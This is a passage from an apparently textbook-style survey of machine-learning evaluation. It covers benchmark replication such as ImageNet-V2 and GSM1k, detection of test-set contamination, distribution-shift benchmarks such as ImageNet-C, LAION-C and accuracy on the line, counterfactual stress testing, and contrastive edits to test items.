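The first bracket is the gain from tuning models to the particular images in the old set, which Recht and colleagues call the adaptivity gap. The middle one is a real difference between the two distributions. The last is random variation from sampling the new set, which with 10,000 images is at most about a percentage point in either direction.

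Comparing scores across many models can help determine whether tuning or a difference in distribution caused the drop, which can't be determined from one model's scores. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the old images, so they should have lost the most if tuning explained the drop. Instead, they lost slightly less. Each extra point on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

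Recht and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 five times, each time holding out a different batch of ImageNet's training images to test it on. The right label was among the model's top five guesses for about 92.6% of the held-out images, compared with 92.5% of the validation images and 84.7% of the new ones. The much-used validation images were therefore no easier than other images from the original collection. However, the researchers accept that tuning could have raised every model's score by roughly the same amount, which would not show up as diminishing returns.

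They concluded that the new images were probably harder, and showed that accuracy depended heavily on which images were chosen. When they took the ten most-selected candidates in each class, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. When they sampled from all candidates with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, it was 3.2 points lower, even though these images had an average selection frequency of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the originals. Either selection frequency misses much of what makes an image hard, or the measured values for old and new images were not comparable.

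### Matching on a noisy measurement

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the values were not comparable. They explain the problem with two piles of coins. Pile A contains rigged coins that always land heads, and pile B contains fair ones. Someone who wants to match B to A tosses every coin ten times and keeps the coins from B that land heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand passes. These coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but if tossed again, they will land heads only about half the time. Nobody can detect the mistake from the first ten tosses, because the coins were chosen for landing heads on them.

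The ten workers who judge an image are like the ten tosses. The Flickr pool contains many poor images, so a candidate that eight out of ten workers select quite likely got lucky with its workers. An ImageNet image that eight out of ten select has already passed one filter, so its true selection frequency (the share of all possible workers who would click on it) is probably higher than the candidate's. The measured frequency is right on average for any given image, but matching on it still fills the new set with images whose true frequencies are lower than measured. The same selection effect inflates the score of the best of 20 models.

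Engstrom and colleagues work out the size of the effect in a simple model. Let the true selection frequency s follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which leans towards higher values, in ImageNet. If n workers judge each candidate, and the researchers accept candidates so that the readings match ImageNet's, the true frequencies in the new set follow the mixture

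[n/(n + α + β)] × Beta(α + 1, β) + [(α + β)/(n + α + β)] × Beta(α, β).

With n = 10 and α = β = 2, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so the new set is 71% the intended distribution and 29% the unfiltered pool.

We can check this by following one image through the process. With these values, an image of true frequency s is 2s times as common in ImageNet as in the pool, so perfect matching would accept images in proportion to 2s. The researchers see only the number of clicks k, and a reading of k out of ten is (k + 2)/7 times as common in ImageNet as in the pool. Since an image gets 10s clicks on average, its chance of acceptance is proportional to

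(10s + 2)/7 = (10/14) × 2s + 4/14.

The first term gives the intended distribution, while the constant 4/14 adds images regardless of quality. The readings in the new set average 60%, as in the old one, but the true frequencies average only 57%. With 40 workers per image, the unfiltered pool's share would fall to 9%, but no finite number of workers would bring it to zero. These values of α and β are only illustrative, so the size of the effect in ImageNet-V2 has to be estimated from data.

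### How much of the drop remains

Engstrom and colleagues measured selection frequency again, with 40 new workers judging each image. The average was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. The new set's apparent lead of 2 points had become a deficit of 4.5.

Both figures are much higher than Recht and colleagues' 71% and 73%, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and accepted only workers with a good record. The bias also appears in the original data, which eases the worry that the change of workers produced the deficit. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original workers per candidate, the chosen images' average selection frequency was 2 to 3 points higher among those five than among the remaining workers. Matching with fewer workers also widened the drop in accuracy, from 12 points with ten workers to 14 with five, as the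 theory predicts.

The researchers then estimated accuracy on ImageNet-V2 with its images reweighted to match the true selection frequencies of the originals. Treating the new readings as exact cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but readings from 40 workers are still noisy, which leaves some bias. The jackknife, a standard correction that estimates bias from how the result changes when one reading is left out, reduced the drop to 4.6. A model that fits the distribution of true frequencies directly reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. By this last estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points come from the matching. The exact split depends on the assumed shapes of the curves, but the matching accounts for at least half of the drop under all three methods.

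The correction also weakens part of the case against overfitting. After it, each point gained on the old set corresponds to a gain of 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, so later models no longer clearly lose less. They do not clearly lose more either, as they would if their progress came from tuning. The remaining 3.6 points could reflect a real difference in distribution, tuning that raised every model's old score equally, or more bias of the same kind. For example, the original images passed screening by workers twice, once when ImageNet was built and again when they were re-judged, while the new images passed only the second screening.

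Anyone who rebuilds a test can largely avoid this problem by choosing items with one set of measurements and checking their difficulty with another.

### A second GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, applied the method to language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021, and its questions have been online since. The researchers had people write a new set, GSM1k, without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team threw out the problems where the two answers differed, about a third of the total. They then dropped more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those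 in GSM8K, which left 1,205 problems.

The size of an answer is known exactly rather than estimated from ten people's opinions, so this matching avoids the problem that affected ImageNet-V2. The team also checked difficulty directly. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from the old set and 4.36 from the new. Two models trained only on data from before 2021 did about equally well on both sets, although models of that age solve so few of these problems that a gap would be hard to see.

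Some models lost up to 8 points on GSM1k. With about 1,200 questions in each set, the gap for a model that scores around 80% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A drop of 8 points is therefore far more than chance would produce, but a drop of 2 or 3 points in a single model could be chance. The evidence is stronger when scores drop across a whole family, as they did for nearly all the Phi and Mistral models. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, lost little or nothing.

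Even the models whose scores dropped did not rely only on memorized answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models may also have seen GSM8K, but can do the arithmetic anyway. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and it seems unlikely that the company excluded GSM8K from the training data of only its largest model.

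### Questions newer than the model

Evaluators can also get unseen questions by using only those written after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) recounts a well-known early example in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to the programming contest site Codeforces before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later.

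In mathematics, competitions supply new questions every year, and the organisers check that they are original. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) test models on these questions soon after each competition. A new exam can be harder than last year's, so for AIME, a qualifying round for the US olympiad, they used human competitors' results to account for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than their 2025 scores and the human results would predict. They take this as a strong sign that the 2024 questions had leaked. The best models still did very well on new questions, with GPT-5 averaging 91.3% over four competitions from 2025.

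There are two reasons to be cautious about that last figure. First, GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after all four competitions, so the questions may have been in its training data, even though they were new when the organisers set them. The leaderboard marks such cases. Second, the tests have only 30 to 40 questions each, and Balunovic and colleagues' confidence intervals treat the four answers they collected per question as independent. For a score of 90% on 30 questions, this gives a standard error of 2.7 points, but the true standard error is 5.5 points if the model always gives the same answer to a question.

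Dated tests also need constant replacement. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the next version of MathArena, adds the 2026 editions of AIME and other competitions. MathArena actively maintains only one of its original benchmarks, Project Euler, a website that keeps publishing new problems.

Other recent comparisons by date have had mixed results. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that three models scored higher on proof problems from before their cutoffs. The gap was 1.01 marks out of 7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 0.4 for o3 and DeepSeek-R1, but only Gemini's gap was statistically significant. *EternalMath* (2026), which takes its problems from research papers, found a negligible drop on problems from papers published after December 2025. Neither result shows much without a measure of difficulty, because harder new problems can produce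 the same gap as a leak, and easier ones can hide it.

*QEDBENCH* (2026) avoids the change of date by comparing university-level proof problems that have solutions online with ones that don't. The average scores differed by only 0.017 (p = 0.32). This is some evidence against simple copying, but an AI research tool searched for the solutions and may have missed some. Failing to find a difference is also not enough to justify the paper's conclusion that success on the benchmark reflects "genuine mathematical deduction".

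The effect is easier to see in forecasting, where a model trained after an event may already know what happened. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions that resolved before their cutoffs. Model rankings on all 208 questions had a correlation of only 0.53 with rankings on 94 clean ones, so the order changed a lot, unlike on ImageNet-V2. Some of that change is probably noise, since a score of around 80% on 94 questions has a standard error of about 4 points.

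### Leaked, tuned to, or just harder

When a model does worse on new questions, the old ones may have leaked into its training data. Its developers may also have tuned it to the old test without training on the questions, for example by choosing the version that scored best. Or the new questions may be harder.

New questions may be harder than the old ones, which would lower everyone's score. To check for this, researchers can test a person or model that could not have benefited from the old set. On GSM1k, people and several leading models did as well as on the old questions, so greater difficulty is a poor explanation for the other models' lower scores. Testing only people is not enough, because items can be harder for models without being harder for people. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images, and had nine graduate students label the images that models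 found hardest in each version. The students scored 0.8 points higher on the new images, although every model had done worse on the new set as a whole. A model that predates the old test is therefore a better control, provided it is good enough at the task for a drop to show.

Leaked test questions can be detected without a drop in score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives a model a few solved examples and one test question, then lets it keep writing past its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write other questions from the same tests, with their answers. It reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test set and 96.3% of HumanEval, including a typing error in one of the programming problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8% and 9.1%, respectively. An exact copy of a long question that was not in the prompt is hard to explain except by a leak.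 Failing to produce one is much weaker evidence that there was no leak, because a model may have seen a question without being able to recite it word for word.

Detecting a leak does not show how much it raised the score. The same paper counts every leaked question as wrong, which cuts ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%. But only 19.9% of the questions had not leaked, so ERNIE must have got about 86% of those right, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. The benefit could be as small as those 6 points, or much larger if most of the questions classed as unleaked were in the training data too. GSM1k-style questions would measure the benefit better than either calculation.

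How much a leak matters also depends on what else the model can do. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers deliberately trained models on the test questions of MATH, a set of competition problems. When they reworded the questions or changed the numbers, the models' scores fell to the level of models that had never seen the test. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that the Llemma models, whose makers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data, scored almost as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K.

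A subtler check, CoDeC, measures whether a model becomes more or less confident about a text after reading other items from the same data set. These extra examples usually raise confidence on unfamiliar text but can lower it on memorised text by disrupting recall. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) applied CoDeC to benchmarks with yearly editions and found that the typical contamination score was 5 to 15 points lower for editions released after a model's cutoff.

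*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used CoDeC on GSM8K. Between 21% and 78% of the items showed signs of memorisation, depending on the model, but none did in a version that kept the problems and redefined the arithmetic operators. The paper concludes that only memorisation can explain the difference. That conclusion seems too strong, because examples would also help a model learn the new operators, which would raise its confidence whether or not it had memorised the originals.

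No comparable check exists for tuning, so the case for it rests on ruling out the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's drop on GSM1k with the probability the model assigned to the text of GSM8K, which should be high if the questions had leaked. The rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its makers had trained it with a second model that scored the steps of its solutions, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this scoring passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems even if the problems never appeared in training.

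A rebuilt test can detect only tuning to the old test's specific questions. A developer who trains a model on thousands of home-made problems in the style of GSM8K will raise its score on GSM1k too, because GSM1k's writers copied that style.

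## Tests drawn from a different distribution

A shortcut that worked on GSM8K probably works on GSM1k too. To make the shortcut fail, an evaluator has to draw the test from a different distribution. The evaluator can apply a known change to existing items, such as blurring photographs (a synthetic shift), or collect data in a different place or by a different method (a natural shift). A synthetic shift takes little work, and because nothing else about the items changes, a drop in the score must come from that change. A natural shift is closer to what the model will face in use, but it usually changes many things at once, so the cause of a drop is harder to find.

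### Distorted photographs

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, was for years the standard synthetic test of image classifiers. It consists of ImageNet validation photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions, each at five levels of severity. Some distortions are harder than others, so the original scoring rule compares each model with AlexNet. If E_{s,c}(f) is the share of images that model f gets wrong under distortion c at severity s, its corruption error is

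CE_c(f) = Σ_s E_{s,c}(f) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet),

where both sums run over the five severities. The average over all the distortions is the mean corruption error.

Suppose a model gets 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of blurred images wrong as the blur increases, while AlexNet gets 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90% wrong. The model's corruption error for blur is 250/400, or 62.5%. But part of that advantage may come from being better at classifying clean images. A relative version of the measure subtracts each model's error on clean images from its error at each blur level. If the clean errors are 25% and 45%, the result is (250 − 125)/(400 − 225), or about 71%. The model still loses fewer points to blur than AlexNet does, but its advantage is smaller than on the first measure.

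The early results were poor. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 models, for example, got most of the heavily pixelated copies wrong.

### New places and new cameras

Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet, a natural-shift test from 2019, by having people photograph household objects at home, with instructions on how to turn each object, where to put it and what angle to shoot from. A chair in an ordinary photograph usually stands upright in a room, so a model can use the room as a cue. Models that had done well on ImageNet did much worse on ObjectNet.

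WILDS (2021) collects ten data sets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different camera traps. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) says WILDS showed that large performance gaps remained on natural shifts even for training methods that excelled on synthetic ones, which is a reason not to rely on distorted images alone. But when a tumour detector loses accuracy at a new hospital, the patients, the scanners and the doctors' labelling habits may all differ, and you can't tell from the score which of these differences matters.

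### Training data that already contain the distortions

Whether a test is a distribution shift depends on what the model trained on. ImageNet's training photographs did not contain ImageNet-C's distortions, so a model trained only on ImageNet had to generalise to them. Later models trained on huge collections of web images, where blurred and noisy pictures are common. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that searching LAION, one such public collection, for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions easily turned up similar pictures. The paper argues that models such as OpenAI's CLIP, trained on web images and their captions, may do well on ImageNet-C because the distortions are familiar to them. The similar pictures make this plausible but don't show how much familiarity helps. Measuring that would require retraining a model without the blurred and noisy images.

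Li and colleagues' replacement for ImageNet-C, LAION-C, uses six distortions that they expect to be rare even online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller photographs, and another covers it with stickers. On a standard measure of the distance between the visual features of two image sets, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues also treat LAION-C's greater difficulty as evidence that it is less familiar. This is weaker evidence, since a picture can be hard simply because a sticker covers the object.

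To check that the distorted pictures were still recognisable, the researchers fine-tuned a large model on other images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on the stickers. Much of the information needed to recognise the pictures must therefore survive the distortion. The experiment also suggests that LAION-C could stop being an out-of-distribution test, as ImageNet-C did, if developers train on it. The researchers ask developers not to do so.

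They also compared 58 models with 19 people. For each distortion, the best model roughly matched or beat the best person, and on the stickers it was far ahead. If each person saw an even mix of images, they judged only about 20 per distortion and severity, while most models judged more than 4,000. The best of 19 scores this noisy will be too high, which favours the people, so chance is unlikely to explain the models' lead. However, the people had only 2.5 seconds to look at each picture.

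Models that withstand these distortions may still recognise objects differently from people. Agreement between models' mistakes and people's ranged from 0 to about 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues think the best models probably use several cues, including the background, so distorting one cue no longer makes them fail.

### Accuracy on the line

A score of 74% on a shifted test could be good or bad, depending on how hard the new items are and how good the model was to begin with. Other models' scores can provide a standard for comparison. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy on the original distribution strongly predicted accuracy on the shifted one for variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The relation held across architectures, training set sizes and training times,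 but was weaker for some synthetic distortions of CIFAR-10 and for the WILDS tissue slides.

A year earlier, Taori and colleagues had used this kind of relation to define effective robustness, the amount by which a model's shifted accuracy exceeds the accuracy that its original score predicts:

effective robustness(f) = shifted accuracy(f) − β(original accuracy(f)),

where β is the trend fitted to many other models. The trend is close to a straight line only after each accuracy has been converted to a probit score. This is the number of standard deviations z for which the normal curve has that share of its area below z. An accuracy of 84%, for example, becomes a score of about 1.

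Suppose the fitted line is

shifted score = 0.9 × original score − 0.41.

A model with an original accuracy of 85% has a score of 1.04. The line predicts a shifted score of 0.52, or 70% accuracy. If the model gets 74%, its effective robustness is 4 points. For a second model with an original accuracy of 90%, the line predicts 77%. If that model gets 76%, its effective robustness is −1 point, but it is still more accurate than the first on the shifted test. Shifted accuracy is therefore the measure to use when choosing a model for the new setting, while effective robustness is more useful for judging whether a training method has done more than raise accuracy generally.

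Chance affects this measure twice, because both scores are noisy. With 1,000 independent questions in each test, the first model's distance from the line has a standard error of about 2.1 points, even if the line is known exactly, so its 4-point lead is just short of significance at the 5% level. Good luck on the original test also makes a model look less robust. If the model's true original accuracy was 85% but it happened to score 87%, the line would predict almost 73% on the shifted test, and the model would seem nearly 3 points less robust than it is.

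The line is also less useful for distinguishing models with nearly equal original scores. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models, for example, would all get almost the same predicted score on HANS, though their actual scores differed widely. Even when the trend is strong across models from 50% to 90% accuracy, models at any one point on it can differ greatly.

Web-scale training also makes it hard to tell why a model is above the line. The model may cope better with unfamiliar images, or its training data may have contained more images like the shifted ones.

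### Shifts that leave the shortcut working

If better scores on the original test reliably bring better scores elsewhere, shortcuts would seem to do little harm. Many researchers have interpreted the line relating the two scores that way. An earlier paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), pointed in the same direction. It found that, across seven collections of data sets, carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as any of the methods it tested that were designed to cope with distribution shift.

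Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that most of these benchmarks shift the shortcuts so little that a model relying on them can still score higher than one that doesn't. According to an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a shift is informative only if the misleading cue either reverses its relation to the right answer or becomes weak enough compared with the noise.

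A small calculation illustrates what "sufficiently" means. Suppose a model sorts photographs into cows and camels using two cues, the animal's shape and the background. Each cue is a number that averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A model that uses only shape is right 84% of the time. A model that adds the two numbers is right 92% of the time, because the noise partly cancels. Now suppose the background's average changes from +1 to k for cows and from −1 to −k for camels. The second model's accuracy becomes Φ((1 + k)/√2), where Φ converts a probit score back into an accuracy.

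| Strength of the background cue, k | Accuracy using shape only | Accuracy using both cues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 84% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 80% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84% | 50% |

When k is 0.6, the model that uses the background loses 5 points but still ranks first, as it did on the original test, so a benchmark with this shift rewards the shortcut. The ranking changes only when k falls below about 0.41.

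The fourth row resembles Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that *OoD Bench* (2022) gives as an example. Its makers coloured the digits red or green so that colour predicted the right answer in training, then reversed that relation in the test. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was supposed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to detect chest tubes instead, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. If the new hospital's X-rays show chest tubes just as often, testing the model there will not reveal its reliance on them. A useful test would include patients with a collapsed lung and no tube yet.

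Salaudeen and colleagues showed mathematically that accuracy on the line, the tendency of models that score higher on the original distribution to also score higher on the shifted one, disappears when a shift meets their condition. Most of the leading data sets they examined still showed this pattern. Stanford HAI's account recommends that researchers prefer benchmarks that don't.

A strong line suggests that a benchmark may not test for shortcuts, but the absence of a line doesn't show that it does. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also break the relation or even reverse it. The evaluator still has to identify a likely shortcut and check that the shift disrupts it. A benchmark with a strong line can still be the right choice if its shift resembles the one the model will face. For example, a wildlife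 charity that plans to move its cameras to a new forest needs to know how accurate the model will be there, whichever cues the model uses.

### Groups for which the order reverses

The benchmark may also contain the right cases but report only an average that hides the results on them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models for each of seven test settings and recorded which shifted items each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, then searched for a large subset of items on which models with higher accuracy on the original distribution did worse. They checked each subset on models they had not used in the search. Without that check, a negative correlation could have been a selection effect.

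For chest X-rays, the correlation between original and shifted accuracy (after conversion to probit scores) was 0.86 on the full shifted set but −0.60 on a subset that contained 77% of the images. The positive trend must come mainly from the remaining 23%. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the items that models most often got wrong gave only a weak one, so neither chance nor general difficulty explains the reversal. For PACS, a set of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a negative correlation contained only 6% of the shifted images.

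In the X-ray example, models that improved overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. Shortcuts could explain this, but so could differences in labelling. The training images came from four collections and the shifted ones from a fifth. If the fifth hospital's staff labelled borderline cases differently, the models that had best learned the labelling habits of the first four collections would be marked wrong on more of those cases. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that accuracy on the line "is often" an artifact of averaging, but changed this in the published version to "can be", which fits the evidence better.

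### Does an artificial shift predict a real one?

A hospital about to buy a new scanner may have no labelled images from it. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, tried to simulate such a shift, then compared the simulation with real data. They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners and tested them on X-rays from another's. In a second experiment, they trained on patients with one recorded sex and tested on patients with the other. They matched the groups by age and by the share of patients with pneumonia, so neither could explain a change in score.

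To make the artificial images, they trained a generative model to represent each X-ray as a set of hidden variables, together with labels for the scanner and the patient's recorded sex. They then changed one label, kept the hidden variables and used the model to regenerate the image. Ideally, changing the scanner label gives the X-ray that the other scanner would have produced of the same patient. For comparison, they applied five classical perturbations to the original images: changes in gamma (which mainly affects mid-tones), contrast, brightness and sharpness, and added blur.

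The table shows how often the redrawn images correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall, and how closely the predicted and real changes correlated. The mammography experiment used breast-density classifiers trained on images from one scanner and tested on images from three others.

| Shift | Direction predicted correctly | Correlation, redrawn images | Correlation, best classical perturbation |
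|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-ray | 100% | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Recorded sex, chest X-ray | 83% | 0.85 | about 0.47 |
| Both together, chest X-ray | 100% | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Scanner, mammography | 96% | 0.69 | lower, figure not given |

The redrawn images were clearly better overall, but the percentages come from small numbers of classifiers. The 83% is 15 out of 18, with a Wilson interval of 61% to 94%. The classifiers also shared training data and test images, so the real uncertainty is greater.

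The redrawn images had a smaller advantage in predicting the size of the change. For X-rays from Philips scanners, predictions from the redrawn images were off by an average of 0.017 (on a measure of how well a classifier ranks pneumonia cases above the rest), compared with 0.041 to 0.045 for the classical perturbations. For one of the mammography scanners, the average error was 0.031, only slightly better than the 0.033 to 0.040 for the classical perturbations, and for another it was slightly worse than for any classical perturbation.

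A buyer may also want to know which of two classifiers will cope better with the same new scanner, but the evidence here is weaker. Stammel and colleagues report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For the scanner shift, it was 0.49. The nine classifiers tested on Philips images generally got worse, while the nine tested on images from the other manufacturer generally got better. If this was true of all 18, both tests would rank 81 of the 153 possible pairs in the same order just because those pairs compare one group with the other. Even a random order within each group would then give a τ of about 0.53. For recorded sex, τ was 0.70, which is too high for a difference between the groups alone to explain.

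The comparison with classical perturbations also somewhat favours the new method. The classifiers had seen blurred and recoloured images in training, so they unsurprisingly coped with more of them. The generative model had trained on images from the target scanners without diagnoses, so it can make up for missing labels but can't simulate a scanner it has never seen.

A simulation can also match the visible change and still give the wrong answer. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, use the example of a music streaming service with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because customers are listening less, and then more of them will leave. It may also fall because a database fault is replacing some of their records with zeros, even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

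The researchers simulated both cases and tried two ways of estimating the model's new F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed cases. Importance weighting assumes that the customers have changed, and gives more weight to past customers who resemble the current ones. Its estimate was off by only 0.01 when customers had changed, but by 0.16 when the fault was the cause. In the fault case, assuming no change in the score would have been off by 0.09. Optimal transport assumes that only the records have changed, and its estimate was off by 0.05 for the fault and 0.41 for the change in behaviour. When both happened together, each method did worse than assuming no change. An evaluator therefore needs some independent evidence of a shift's cause before simulating it.

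### The worst-performing group in existing data

An evaluator with no new data can instead look for a group in the existing test set on which the model does badly. The obvious approach, collecting the cases that the model got wrong, would always find a group with 0% accuracy. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, avoid this by choosing cases by their characteristics. The evaluator names some variables Z whose mix must stay the same, some variables W that may shift, and the share q of cases to keep. If μ(W, Z) is the model's expected error on cases with those characteristics, the worst-case error is

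R_q = max_h (1/q) E[h(W, Z) μ(W, Z)], subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z] = q,

where h is the probability of keeping a case. The condition means that the same share of every type of patient has to stay in the group.

For example, suppose that doctors order a blood test for a fifth of 500 young patients and a fifth of 500 old patients. The model's error is 2% for untested young patients, 10% for tested young and untested old patients, and 20% for tested old patients, which averages 7.8% overall. An evaluator who wants to know what would happen if doctors ordered more tests sets q to 40% and holds age fixed. The worst group then has 200 young and 200 old patients, half of each tested, and its error is 10.5%. Without the age condition, the evaluator could get 12.5% by picking mostly old patients, but that figure would also reflect the change in age.

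In practice, μ is unknown, so Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate it with a second model. They fit that model on one part of the data and use it to select cases from another, so a patient's own result does not affect whether they are selected. They also correct for errors in the second model's estimates. The method needs more data for smaller groups.

They tried it on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in emergency patients. They let lab test ordering shift and held demographics and sepsis status fixed. Doctors at the original hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients. The rate was 23% among the 39% of patients on whom the model performed worst, and also 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the worst-case estimate. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and the method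 predicts only that accuracy should be no lower than the estimate.

The search also gave a clue to the cause. In the worst groups, an order for the test was less closely associated with sepsis. Ordering a test is a sign of a doctor's suspicion, as surgical ink was on the skin lesions, but it is a weaker sign in a hospital that tests nearly everyone.

Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model is safe under a wide range of testing habits, because doubling the rate of tests lowered its accuracy only slightly. But accuracy is a poor basis for that conclusion. Only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, and the method holds that share fixed, so a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be about 98% accurate in every group. A measure that gives more weight to missed cases would be more informative.

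The method also cannot find failures in situations missing from the data. For example, records from an emergency department cannot show how the model would perform in intensive care, because some intensive care events never happen in an emergency department.

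## Small edits to the same question

When a model scores lower on new cases, the cases may just be harder. A contrastive test, which compares a model's answers to a question and to a slightly edited version of it, can remove much of this doubt. But the evaluator has to know how the edit should change the right answer, if at all, and how often the model changes its answer after edits that shouldn't change the right one.

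### Edits that should and should not change the answer

Misspelling a word, paraphrasing the question or reordering the options should not change the right answer. If the model's answer changes, its original answer may have depended on the wording or layout.

A model can pass this kind of test by ignoring most of the question. Suppose a classifier calls a film review positive whenever it contains the word "wonderful". Typos elsewhere in the review won't change its answer. To detect this flaw, an evaluator needs edits that should change the answer, such as turning "the acting is wonderful" into "the acting is far from wonderful". A contrast set is a test item plus edited versions like this one, each with its own right answer. Evaluators often give credit only if the model gets every version right. With pairs of opposite reviews that both contain "wonderful", the classifier scores 50% on single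 reviews but 0% on pairs. Random guessing would pass 25% of the pairs.

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, made both kinds of edit to items from six language tasks. Changing "Billy beat Tommy" to the passive keeps the meaning, while changing "Bob sued Bill" to "Bill sued Bob" may not. For four of the tasks, paid annotators labelled the edited items without seeing the original labels, and the researchers dropped items with no clear answer. Their score counts every item on which the model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

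U = (100/N) Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|,

where oᵢ is 1 if the model gets the original item i right and 0 if not, and mᵢ is the same for the edited item. Across eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, negation did especially great damage. Fluent changes of syntax or style also did more damage than flipped letters.

A more drastic edit removes something the question needs. If questions ask for a diagnosis from an X-ray, deleting the X-rays should make them unanswerable, and a model that has to pick one of four options should score about 25%. A score of 60% would mean that the model can often get the answer from the text alone. That is mainly a fault in the test, because the model may still use the X-ray when it is there. Replacing each X-ray with one that shows a different diagnosis would test directly whether it does.

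An evaluator can also replace the correct option with "none of the above", which then becomes the right answer. A model that picks whichever option looks most familiar will now choose a wrong one. However, rejecting three options is harder than recognising one, and some models may tend to avoid "none of the above". The evaluator can also test the effect of replacing a wrong option with the phrase. Suppose a model's score falls from 80% to 60% when the phrase replaces the right option, and to 75% when it replaces a wrong one. The presence of the phrase alone may then account for about 5 of the 20 points lost.

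### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Some edits change the right answer but not the method for finding it. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. If they all have the same parents, the brother's sisters are Alice and her M sisters, so the answer is M + 1. The usual mistake is to leave out Alice and answer M.

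The researchers wrote four versions:

| Version | Brothers | Sisters | Mentioned first | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | Brothers | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Sisters | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | Sisters | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | Brothers | 2 |

The June 2023 release of GPT-4 attempted each of these 60 times. It was almost always wrong on version 3 and almost always right on version 4. With 60 attempts, the standard error is at most 6.5 points, so prediction noise cannot explain the gap. Its average over the four versions was about 48%, which on its own would suggest that it gets each version right about half the time.

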